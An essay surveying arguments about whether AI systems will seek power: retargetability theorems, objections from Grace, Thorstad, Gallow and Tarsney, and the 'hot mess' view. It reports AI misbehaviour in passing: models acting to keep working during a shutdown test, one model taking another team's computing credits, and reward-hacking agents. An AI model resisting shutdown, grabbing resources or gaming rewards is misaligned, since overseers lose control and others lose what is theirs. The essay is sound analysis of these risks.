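The theorem is that every orbit then contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as parameters that favour A.

To prove it, suppose that k parameters in an orbit favour A. Applying the first permutation to all of them gives k parameters that favour B. These are all different, because reversing the permutation takes each one back to the parameter we started from. The second permutation gives another k, and by the third condition none of them is in the first batch. After n permutations we have n × k different parameters that favour B, and the orbit may contain more. In Pac-Man k is 2 and n is 2, which gives the four versions in the table.

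The third condition prevents double counting. Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial chooser that goes to the ghost for three of the six versions of its parameter and survives for the other three. Either swap turns each of the first three into one of the other three, so the two swaps together give six results. Only three of these are different, since each turns up twice, and counting all six would make survival seem twice as common as death.

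The number n improves on the 2021 theorem, which showed only that at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The new paper proves a conjecture Turner and his colleagues had made, that if going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, it will be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

### Choosers that don't maximise

Nothing in the proof requires the procedure to choose the best outcome. We can run several other choosers on the same six versions of the utility function and count how many make survival more likely than death:

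| Chooser | Rule | Favour survival | Favour death | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Picks the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimiser | Picks the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | Picks each outcome with a probability proportional to exp(utility) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficer, threshold 7 | Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
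| Random | Ignores the utilities and picks each outcome equally often | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stubborn | Always picks the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The minimiser behaves like the maximiser because the ghost has the lowest utility in only two of the six versions. The Boltzmann-rational chooser usually picks the best outcome but sometimes makes mistakes. It dies 99.3% of the time when the ghost is worth 10, and 0.7% of the time when the ghost is worth 5. Dividing the utilities by 100 makes it much more careless, and it then dies only 35% of the time even when the ghost is worth 10. All six versions then favour survival, so in this example weaker optimisation makes survival more common.

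Turner and Tadepalli say that two-thirds of the versions also strictly favour survival for the satisficer with a threshold of 3. This is a slip, since only two of the six do and the other four are ties. The theorem still holds because no version favours death.

The theorem doesn't apply to the stubborn chooser because changing its utility function doesn't change what it does. Conversely, a procedure doesn't need a utility function to be retargetable. One of the paper's choosers takes a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1, so it survives under five of its six settings.

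The general result covers every procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options, provided that B contains n copies of A. Quantilisers are one example. They pick at random from the best few per cent of their options, and their inventor proposed them as a safer alternative to maximisers. Turner concluded that the difficulty with systems based on expected utility is that they are so easy to retarget, and therefore to aim at the wrong goal, rather than that they maximise too hard.

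This argument seems to undermine a natural remedy for Bostrom's paperclip maker, which is to let it stop at "good enough". A satisficer would not check its 32 paperclips for ever, but if most acceptable plans involve running a factory, a satisficer that picks a plan at random will probably run a factory.

However, people who settle for good enough usually take the first acceptable option they find, rather than listing all the acceptable options and choosing one at random. Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 3 considers the ghost first. The ghost is worth 10 or 5 in four of the six versions, so this satisficer dies in those four and survives in the other two. The theorem does not apply, since no permutation can turn four different versions into two. A system that considered modest plans before ambitious ones might therefore seek power much less often than one that chose at random, even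 with the same threshold.

### Leaving the first room

For a less artificial case, Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The player starts in a room and has five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump.

If we permute the rewards among the five actions, down is the best action in only a fifth of the permutations, so a maximiser tends to do something else. But if every action except down kills the player, the same count implies that a maximiser tends to die, because we counted actions and not what they lead to. To reach a conclusion about power, we have to count the outcomes that the agent could bring about later in the game.

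The paper therefore assigns a reward to each screen that the player might see after 1,000 steps. Many more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it. If there were 50 inside and 5,000 outside, at least 100 times as many versions of any reward function would favour leaving. (These figures are invented.)

Most of these reward functions would look like random noise, and nobody would write one. A more realistic reward depends only on the values of the four kinds of item. The first room contains a key but none of the other three kinds. The key's value can be swapped with that of any of those three, and Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least three times as many versions of the reward favour leaving the room as favour staying.

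### From choosers to training procedures

The agents in these calculations find the best final screen without having to learn the game. Real agents have to learn, so the paper treats the whole training procedure as the decision-maker. The procedure takes a reward function as its parameter and produces a trained policy, which leads to some outcome when the agent acts. Retargetability is a property of this procedure, not of the trained policy that may seek power.

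A training procedure is retargetable from staying to leaving if there is one permutation of the rewards such that, whenever training with the original rewards would produce agents that usually stay, training with the permuted rewards produces agents that usually leave. Experimenters can check this without knowing the optimal policy. They can swap two rewards, train again and see whether the agents' behaviour changes to match, although they can't test every reward function.

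Turner and Tadepalli prove that one simple training procedure passes. A program tries the five opening actions, records the reward for each and settles on the one with the best record. If one action is strictly the best, the program ends up choosing it with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)^T

where ε is the share of steps on which it experiments and T is the number of steps. If it experiments on a tenth of its steps and trains for 100, this is about 92%. The program therefore behaves much like a maximiser, and the same counting argument applies to it.

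DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, scores zero in Montezuma's Revenge because it never gets the first key. It can't learn from rewards it never finds, so no choice of item values makes it leave the first room. An algorithm that could explore a few more rooms could learn to fetch the sword if the sword were worth more than the key. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much more of the game, is probably even more retargetable.

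Turner gives another example of how limited exploration can break the symmetry. An agent has a trillion actions. Two lead to chocolate, and the rest are split evenly between candy and a hug. Permuting the rewards treats all three outcomes alike, but a training procedure that tries actions one at a time will almost certainly never find the chocolate. With unlimited training it would find all three, and the theorem would apply again.

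Turner and Tadepalli also exclude the case where every reward is zero. Permuting zeros changes nothing, so if an agent tends to stay in the first room when it has no reward to learn from, no permutation will make it leave.

They infer from these examples that better training procedures will be more retargetable, because people want to train agents for whatever task they choose. Once training is good enough, agents should therefore tend to seek power in the real world. They present this as speculation. The argument depends on different reward functions giving agents different internal goals, as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change what he cares about.

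### Two senses of retargetability

Turner says he uses "retargetability" in a sense similar to Flint's, although for his purposes the change doesn't have to be microscopic. The definitions also differ in other ways.

Flint's definition of retargetability applies to a physical system while it is running. The system has to optimise both before and after its target changes, and one new target is enough. Turner and Tadepalli's definition applies to a decision procedure across all the permutations of its parameter. A permutation may change every number in a reward function, and the procedure doesn't have to optimise at any point. Its choice only has to move from one set of outcomes to the other, and the strength of the result depends on how many permutations can cause that move.

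The random chooser meets Turner and Tadepalli's definition trivially, because it never favours dying and so there is nothing to switch. But it doesn't meet Flint's, because it has no target before or after the change.

A neural network can also be retargetable in one sense but not the other. Suppose developers reward a network for reaching the cherry. If rewarding it for reaching the apple would have produced a network that reaches the apple, the training procedure is retargetable. But the finished network runs without the reward, and there may be no small change that redirects it. Its operators might then find it hard to correct, even though it would have been easy to train it differently. An agent built on a language model may be retargetable in both senses, because a few words of instruction can redirect it while it runs, and those words can also serve as the parameter of a decision procedure.

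Neither kind of retargetability involves power by itself. If Flint's robot can carry the vase to any of ten rooms, nine-tenths of its settings send it somewhere other than the first room. This has nothing to do with power, because the robot needs the same abilities and resources to reach each room. The theorem supports a conclusion about power only when the agent must gain or keep power to reach the larger set of outcomes.

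### Random outcomes and random actions

The random chooser survives two-thirds of the time in Pac-Man, whatever its utility function. The theorem therefore does not require the agent to prefer some outcomes to others, let alone to maximise anything. However, a Pac-Man that moves at random will soon run into a ghost.

To explain the difference, Turner and Tadepalli compare turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a random destination. Their random chooser selects one of the possible outcomes and then follows a policy that reaches it.

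Suppose the fruit is ten junctions away, with two turnings at each, and every wrong turning leads to a ghost. An agent that moves at random would reach the fruit about once in 1,024 attempts, but the random chooser takes all ten correct turnings whenever it selects the fruit. A real system would need planning or training to do this, and if things could go wrong along the way, it would also need something like Flint's robustness. So the theorem assumes that the agent can reach whatever outcome it selects, even though it doesn't assume that the agent has a sensible goal. This ability is a large part of what people usually mean by optimisation.

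The result also depends on what we count as an outcome. Suppose Pac-Man can choose between three ways to die, and his utility function can assign them different values. Three of the five outcomes are now deaths. If we assign five different numbers to these outcomes in every possible way, a maximiser dies in 72 of the 120 assignments.

A defender of the argument can reply that the real world is different, because a machine that stays on can steer events in many ways, whereas one that is off can't choose anything. This is plausible for a robot with lasting goals, but it is a premise about the world that the theorem does not prove, and it is false for some systems. For example, if the outcomes are the texts that a language model could write in a single reply, the model can already write any of them, and more money or computers would not add to the list.

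The theorem also gives every permutation equal weight, but developers are more likely to choose some reward functions than others, and training may make some goals much more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledged the point about reward functions in 2021. Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading power-seeking theorems face five challenges.

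### Imitation and other exceptions

Turner and Tadepalli list three situations in which their results don't apply or aren't worrying. First, the AI may share people's interests, in which case we may want it to protect itself, as a mapping robot might. Second, its decision-making may not be retargetable. Third, it may be retargetable only over its actions, not over final outcomes, which seems less dangerous but also less useful.

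Turner's main example of a system that isn't retargetable through a utility function is one trained by imitation. A system that copies people is biased towards what they did in its training examples, and most of those people were not trying to seize power. A drawback he points out is that it may be hard to get a perfect imitator to do a backflip if you can't do one yourself. He sees a tension between wanting an AI that can carry out ambitious plans and wanting one that is hard to misdirect.

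Whether imitation escapes the argument depends on what we treat as the parameter. An imitator might copy whichever ending was most common in its training examples. If ten examples ended with the ghost, five with the apple and none with the cherry, it would go to the ghost. Permuting these totals gives the same six versions as before, and four of them favour survival. But the actual examples are fixed, so we can predict what the imitator will do from them, and the rest of the orbit is irrelevant. The same would be true of an agent trained by reinforcement learning if we knew which reward function its developers had chosen and what the agent had learned from it.

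Turner's other exception is reinforcement learning that never reaches the situations where power is available, as with DQN in the first room. In 2022 he and Tadepalli thought this explained why training agents was not yet dangerous. They believed the agents of the time could not learn the complex series of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes. That reassurance is now out of date, because in Palisade's shutdown test, though it was artificial, o3 and GPT-5 were clearly able to take the actions needed to keep working.

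Turner had suggested a warning sign for this change. He thought people should start to expect power-seeking as a means to other goals if training becomes highly retargetable in real-world settings, over longer and longer tasks.

### What Turner now thinks of the theorems

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) took the theorems as support for a very pessimistic view. He predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. He also put the probability that AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%.

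He already doubted part of the framework in September 2021, when he told Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021) that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural or improper way to think about the properties we want from a very powerful AI agent.

Turner's main criticism of his own work concerns reward. In 2022 he argued that reward changes a network's parameters during training, which affects how the network behaves in new situations. But he argued that this does not ensure the network will pursue reward. Turner and Tadepalli mention this argument in a footnote. If it is right, we can't work out what a trained network will do by finding the optimal policy for its reward function, however many reward functions we consider.

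Turner now thinks that the 2021 paper badly mistakes reward for the agent's goal, and that the 2022 paper makes the same mistake to a lesser degree. A critic once told him it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. Turner has since said that the critic was right, and that ignoring the point was a serious error that made his work much less useful.

He is still proud of the first paper and thinks the second has a chance of applying to realistic agents and training procedures. But he was reluctant to publicise the second because he considered the usual worries about utility maximisation subtly mistaken and thought sharing the result would make matters worse. By September 2024 he was also much less pessimistic about technical alignment, and most of his remaining concern was about people misusing AI.

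In his view, the theorems still describe decision-makers that care about results in the world, such as how many diamonds or paperclips a plan would produce. The utility function in the theorem would then be one that the system represents internally and uses to plan, rather than the reward function that the developers wrote. Such a system is close to being an optimiser in Hubinger's sense, like the network that plans deliveries, but few of the choosers in the Pac-Man example resemble it.

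## The objection that wider definitions leave out what the argument needs

Far more systems optimise in Flint's sense than maximise expected utility. That makes it easier to show that a real AI system optimises, but harder to infer from this that it will seek power, because many of the additional systems have no use for power. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, raises this problem for the word "goal-directed". Training or economic pressure may well produce AI systems with goals in some sense, but she doubts that it has to be the sense in which most goals become dangerous.

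### One goal, two systems

Utility maximisation does make a large class of goals dangerous. A maximiser never passes up a chance to make its preferred outcome more likely, so anything that gives it leverage over the outcome is worth having, potentially including every resource in the universe. Goals that look compatible can then conflict. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project could fail for lack of energy, the two people are competitors. (She exempts utility functions that are easy to satisfy or that cover only the near future.)

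She calls a system a "pseudo-agent" if it pushes towards a goal without maximising a utility function. This covers every goal-directed system that could exist, since exact maximisation takes too much computation, but some come much closer to it than others. Her spectrum runs from a thermostat to a system that keeps a room at 68°F (20°C) by taking every opportunity that is worth the resources it takes, even if that means funding research or building a mining empire.

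Suppose a maximiser and a simple controller both have the goal of keeping a house at 20°C. The maximiser tries to get as many hours as possible in the year with the house at that temperature. It loses about 90 hours a year to boiler faults and 336 when the owner turns the heating off while she is on holiday. It can gain the 336 hours by disabling the off switch and most of the 90 by getting a second boiler. If taking over the local power station would gain one more hour, it will do that too, unless its utility function penalises the takeover.

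The controller can turn the heating on or off and open or close the windows, which gives it four options. Every minute it predicts the temperature an hour ahead under each option and picks the one that comes closest to 20°C. If a visitor leaves the door open, the controller corrects for the draught, so the house is an optimising system in Flint's sense. The controller also searches over scored options, as an optimiser in Hubinger's sense does, and we can predict its behaviour very well from the goal of 20°C. But it has no use for a power station, and it stops when the owner switches it off, because none of its four options affects the switch.

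Grace describes a more elaborate system of this kind, built from a huge number of if-then rules about how to move in each situation. It might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a new way to get a tidy house. It also wouldn't try to make itself more coherent, unless its rules happened to lead it to think about improving itself. She can also imagine AI systems that plan and forecast for Walmart the way a person hired to raise its profits would, but never consider manipulating everybody's brains.

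Developers may build something closer to the maximiser, because buyers want systems that can work out for themselves how to reach an objective. But if maximisers tend to do damage, even on a small scale, buyers have a reason not to want full maximisers. Employers, too, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

Pressure towards coherence might not produce a maximiser either. In one of Grace's examples, a system prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices an inconsistency about oranges and pears and decides to rate them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because its other comparisons now imply that apples are better than pears, but it still prefers pears to apples. Grace suspects that failed repairs like this are rarer than successful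 ones, but says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is or how goal-directed a system would have to be to cause a disaster.

Her logical point is hard to dispute, but one of her descriptions of the market is out of date. In 2022 she described a possible economy in which people mostly wanted systems like GPT or DALL-E, which transform an input without trying to change the world. Developers now sell coding agents that keep working until a program passes its tests. Soares's argument about long tasks applies to these agents, since a system with four fixed options will not finish a novel engineering project. But a system with many options will not necessarily use all of them. When GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 ran short of computing credits in the office test, only GLM-5.1 took credits from another team.

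### From useful to dangerous

Even a system that considers every option may decide against seeking power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims, which we can state for power as follows:

- Goal Realization: having power would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
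- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit from it. Thorstad objects that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even harder to infer. Most people sometimes pursue money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity, which most people would not enjoy. The argument for catastrophic risk depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but a model taking 500 computing credits is evidence only for Goal Pursuit.

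The philosopher Dmitri Gallow makes a similar distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. He accepts that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but says he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he cares more about the time it would take. Some people have told him that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligent agent little. He answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so a claim about low costs is already a claim about the agent's desires. This answer works for costs such as harm to other people, which greater ability does not reduce. It is less convincing for time and the risk of failure, because a more capable agent would have to give up less of whatever else it wanted to do.

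### Whether misalignment closes the gap

A defender might say that AI systems won't share the scruples that keep people from robbing banks. Thorstad calls this the argument from misalignment, which holds that people will deploy AI systems with goals that people don't want them to have, and that such systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He first replies that misalignment can be trivial. A system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous, a misaligned system would have to care far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or care so much about something else that the amount it could get would outweigh that harm.

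Defenders have several reasons to expect serious misalignment. Developers may reward the wrong thing. One agent that was supposed to water tomatoes got its reward by putting a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any dry tomatoes. A goal may also generalise badly. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. And a system with bad goals may have a reason to hide them.

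Thorstad accepts that such failures happen, but says that no known example is anywhere near severe enough and that many depend on very simple systems. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and it refused on moral grounds.

That refusal is weak evidence, because a model could write the same thing when somebody describes an atrocity to it and still take another team's computing credits during a long task. But it is fair to ask for an argument about degree, and Shah's argument needs one too. Shah relied on the fragility of value. Grace replies that a picture of a face is fragile in the same way, because it looks wrong without a nose, yet image generators trained on many faces almost never leave the nose out. Their errors are smaller, and defenders of Shah's argument would have to show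 that small errors in values are catastrophic too.

### What the theorems leave open

Some writers hoped to avoid these disputes by proving that most goals lead to power-seeking. In 2024, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raised five challenges to such proofs, including "premise shifting", the charge that the theorems prove something other than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, which is useful even to an agent that wants to save the whales. They conjectured, but did not prove, that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

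Another challenge is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* illustrates this with a model that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015. The model's universe has several regions, each containing bits. An agent can burn a 1 in any region for a unit of energy and use that energy to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere. The agent gives each region a weight and tries to maximise the weighted number of 1s. Suppose the region where people live has a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 3. Moving a 1 from the human region to the other then adds 2 to the total, so the agent burns the 1s in the human region. If we swap the weights, resources flow into the human region instead, and Thorstad thinks designers would naturally give it a high weight.

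This answer overlooks that the weight applies to the number of 1s in the human region, not to the welfare of the people there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that their agent never leaves the region alone. With a low weight it burns all the region's bits, and with a high one it burns some and sets many of the others to 1. Designers would have to specify what is good for people, which is harder than specifying how much their region matters.

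Two more challenges concern how the theorems model the agent's mind. The theorems use tools from simple forms of reinforcement learning to describe an agent clever enough to overpower humanity, and many of them leave out moral understanding and motivation. A defender can accept that the agent would understand morality but deny that this would motivate it. By Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so an agent could know that people consider something wrong and do it anyway. Thorstad holds that defenders have to argue for this lack of motivation, since existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements.

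### The Dreamland problem

The fifth challenge is that a danger may be easy to remove. Thorstad develops it by altering an example from Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms. Shutting down leads to a single state that the agent can never leave, while each room contains several states. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. Nothing happens there except harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep.

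We can see the effect on the theorem with some invented numbers. Suppose the two rooms contain four states in which the agent could settle, and it cares only about the reward for the state where it ends up. If we count every permutation of the rewards equally, the best state is equally likely to be any of them:

| Harmless option | States in it | States in the rooms | Share of permutations in which the agent takes the harmless option |
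|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Small Dreamland | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Large Dreamland | 36 | 4 | 90% |

The reasoning that made us expect the agent to avoid shutdown should now make us expect it to go and count sheep. If a defender accepts this, we can easily make agents harmless by teaching them about Dreamland. The defender will more plausibly say that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike and treat them as one. But then we can't learn much from counting states, and we can no longer infer that agents will avoid shutdown from its being a single state.

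A defender could still say that the states outside Dreamland differ in ways that matter to most agents, because they involve different events in the world. This reasonable reply relies on a claim about what agents care about, and the theorem was supposed to work without one. Splitting Pac-Man's death into three deaths raised the same problem.

Thorstad's 2026 paper adds that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent that values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each and two in the right room at 1 each will shut itself down. If we swapped the values of shutdown and a state in the right room, the agent would go right, but it acts on the values it has. Permuted values matter only if a slightly different design or training process could easily have produced them.

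He compares this with meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. He could also blackmail or murder her, and each added crime creates more permutations of these values in which he does something terrible, but the extra options hardly change the chance that he will. The comparison is fair if training shapes an AI's values about as reliably as upbringing shaped his. Defenders of the power-seeking argument doubt that training is this reliable, and counting permutations can't settle whether it is.

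### What follows from random desires

Gallow grants the defenders more than Thorstad does. He supposes that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has desires that we should treat as a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do. Sia gives every complete way the world could go a number, and the draw meets three conditions:

- We expect the same number, on average, for every possible world.
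- The number for a world is as likely to be above that average by a given amount as below it.
- The number for one world tells us nothing about the number for another.

In a one-off decision, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer one act as any other, even if one would gain her great wealth and the other would destroy her. This is because every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which whatever she liked more than average she likes less than average by the same amount, so her preference between the two acts is reversed.

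With three or more acts, some are more likely than others to be the best. One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures this as follows:

Concentration of an act = √(the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible outcomes)

An act with one certain outcome scores 1, a coin toss scores 0.71, and an act with four equally likely outcomes scores 0.5. If the numbers Sia assigns also follow a bell curve, with the same spread for every world, an act with a higher score is more likely to be her best option. This is because the best of several options is seldom middling, and a certain outcome may be very good or very bad by her standards, whereas an average over many outcomes is usually close to the middle.

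The effect can be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%, compared with a third each if the choice were random. He also proves that every act has at least a 25% chance of being chosen in a three-way choice, and at least a 12.5% chance in a four-way choice, as long as Sia can care about everything that distinguishes the acts.

He finds two other biases, one towards keeping Sia's present desires, which was on Bostrom's list, and one towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds none towards survival, better cognition, new technology or more resources. The bias towards more choices can conflict with survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same decision again. Roulette offers more choices, so this bias makes her more likely to play.

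Even the bias towards keeping desires is controversial. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because once an agent has given up a goal, not pursuing it no longer means failing to pursue a goal the agent has.

The result about pairs of acts is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence than it appears. In the online discussion of a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a reader described a world of 1,000 numbers, which an agent has a million steps to change. The reader expected most agents with random goals to begin by improving their technology or gathering resources, because this would give them more control later. Gallow replied that more plans may begin this way, which would make Sia somewhat more likely to choose one, but that such plans also leave more to chance, which would make her less likely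 to. He didn't know which effect would be larger.

The reader answered that Gallow's result compares complete plans, while the question about power is how a plan begins. Suppose an agent can start by upgrading its technology, which leaves nine possible plans, or carry on without the upgrade, which leaves one. Even if all ten plans are equally likely to be best, the best plan begins with the upgrade nine times out of ten. The reader also revised the example to remove both effects that Gallow had mentioned. In the new version, the number of available actions stays the same and nothing is uncertain, but each step changes a number by 0.01 without the upgrade and by 0.1 after it, so the upgraded agent can change the world much more. The reader still expected nearly all random goals to favour upgrading first. That is plausible, though the reader did not prove it and admitted that it depends somewhat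 on how one draws the goals.

Other readers rejected the assumption that how much an agent values one world is independent of how much it values another, since an agent will probably value similar worlds similarly. One added that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to goals is to use the goals that real training produces. This counts against the power-seeking theorems as much as against Gallow.

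### A partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to recover what is true in the claim that power is a convergent goal. He considers an expected-utility maximiser with a random utility function, which chooses between two positions that lead to further choices and chance events. He then defines three strengths of convergence:

- Weak: the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other.
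- Strict: it is more likely to choose the more powerful position.
- Absolute: it chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

Each has to hold however we draw the utility function, provided the draw treats all outcomes alike, excludes no kind of utility function and has no chance of producing an agent that is indifferent to everything.

Power, for Tarsney, is the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. One position gives more power than another if the agent can bring about a wider range of probability distributions from it, and "wider" can mean several things:

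| What the more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| Every distribution that the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Every distribution that the other offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | Absolute |
| The same as the first row, but only after we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| The same as the second row, but only after we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

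Survival roughly fits the first row, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same results as if it had died. Money and energy come closer to the second row if they help with every goal.

Gallow warned that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true but uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results also show that agents may take risks to gain power. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 from its present position and 0.8 from a more powerful one, but gets 0 if it tries to move and fails. It will try if the chance of failure is below one in four. Thorstad distinguishes finding power useful from pursuing it dangerously. Whether the first leads to the second then depends partly on the utilities of the two positions and the chance of failure.

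But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still be a convergent goal. Different agents want different kinds of power. An agent that finds nearly every outcome excellent mostly wants to prevent the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants to make its few favourites more likely.

The first two rows below apply his proof to ten outcomes, and the third adds a position of near-absolute power. The easy agent values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, and the hard agent values one at 1 and nine at 0. The table gives the expected utility of each position:

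| What the agent can do | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely | 1.000 | 0.111 |
| Raise one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine equally likely | 0.917 | 0.250 |
| Bring about any one outcome with 99% probability | 0.999 | 0.990 |

The two agents disagree about the first two positions, so we can't predict a choice between them without knowing something about the agent's goals. Near-absolute power makes prediction easier because it almost guarantees the hard agent what it wants, and the easy agent also prefers it to the second position. But the easy agent would not give up the first position for near-absolute power, because it already has everything it wants there. Tarsney allows for this exception, and for cases where seeking power has serious drawbacks for the agent.

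He concludes that convergence will be a good guide to how future AI systems behave if they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be of little help if their world is like ours, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for that much power and seeking power is very risky.

Tarsney also doesn't claim that an agent's power must come at other people's expense. If several friends order a pizza together and would all go along with whatever any of them suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney also leaves open whether real AI systems will have anything like random goals. He does reply to those who think a merely strict bias is too weak to matter, arguing that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be reason enough to worry.

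### Which objections depend on the definition

Grace's objection applies only to the wider definitions. By definition, a maximiser takes the best option available to it, whereas Flint's definition does not mention options, and a system with an internal search may look at only a few. A goal that predicts a system's behaviour well in ordinary conditions may stop predicting it when a new opportunity appears. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers systems that choose without maximising, but it assumes they can reach whatever outcome they select.

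Thorstad's bank example, however, also applies to maximisers. His refusal to rob a bank is consistent with maximising a utility function that gives robbery a very low score. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises convergence scenarios for treating an intelligent agent as a unitary optimiser with one overriding goal, but a single utility function can give weight to hundreds of things. Having many goals therefore doesn't in itself stop an agent from harming people; at least one of those goals must count heavily enough against it.

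The objections to counting goals also apply to every definition, because Dreamland is a problem for any argument about what "most goals" favour. Sharadin raises a more basic objection, which also applies to every definition, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal, and he finds accounts based on probability and on fit inadequate.

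Replacing the maximiser with a weaker kind of agent therefore leaves most of these objections in place. Part of the best defence also no longer applies, because Tarsney's proofs assume expected-utility maximisation. An agent that settles for the first acceptable position may stay there when a more powerful position becomes available, even if the more powerful position is better for every goal the agent could have.

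*Instrumental Convergence*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the thesis with a comparison to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. The comparison illustrates Goal Pursuit well, but it doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since drivers pay for their fuel and hardly any try to seize the refinery. The supplement's answer is that the danger comes from indifference, not malice. A driver who cared nothing for other people would pay only if stealing was harder, so this reply depends on whether training produces systems that are indifferent to people.

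## The objection that language models are dynamical systems, not optimisers

Most of the objections so far assume that an AI system steadily pursues something, and ask whether power would help it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, question whether AI systems are that steady. A system with the wrong goal might seize power as a step towards it, but only if it keeps pursuing that goal competently for a long time. The paper, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reports that language models tend instead to go wrong in different ways on different attempts at a long task. If more capable systems are like this too, we should expect accidents more than takeovers. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

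Their theoretical reason is that a language model is a dynamical system. Its state is the text so far. At each step the model adds a fragment, usually chosen with some randomness, and the longer text becomes the next state. Nothing in this rule moves the text towards a goal. Developers have to train the model to act as an optimiser, and also to do what people intend. In the paper, an optimiser is a system that makes steady progress towards a fixed objective, whether or not it runs the kind of internal search that defines a mesa-optimiser. Hägele and colleagues say it is unclear whether acting as an optimiser or doing what people intend will hold up better in very capable systems.

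### The hot mess theory and its survey

The idea comes from a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote the paper. His "hot mess theory" is that more intelligent entities generally behave less coherently. People, for example, seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they change their goals and undermine their own plans.

To test this, he asked four volunteers to list 60 entries, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Hägele and colleagues report that entries ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent, among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike.

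Eleven raters is a small sample, and those who judged coherence often disagreed widely. The instructions also combined several questions, including how well a single utility function explains the entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermines itself. A company with many unrelated aims might fit a single utility function poorly but rarely undermine itself.

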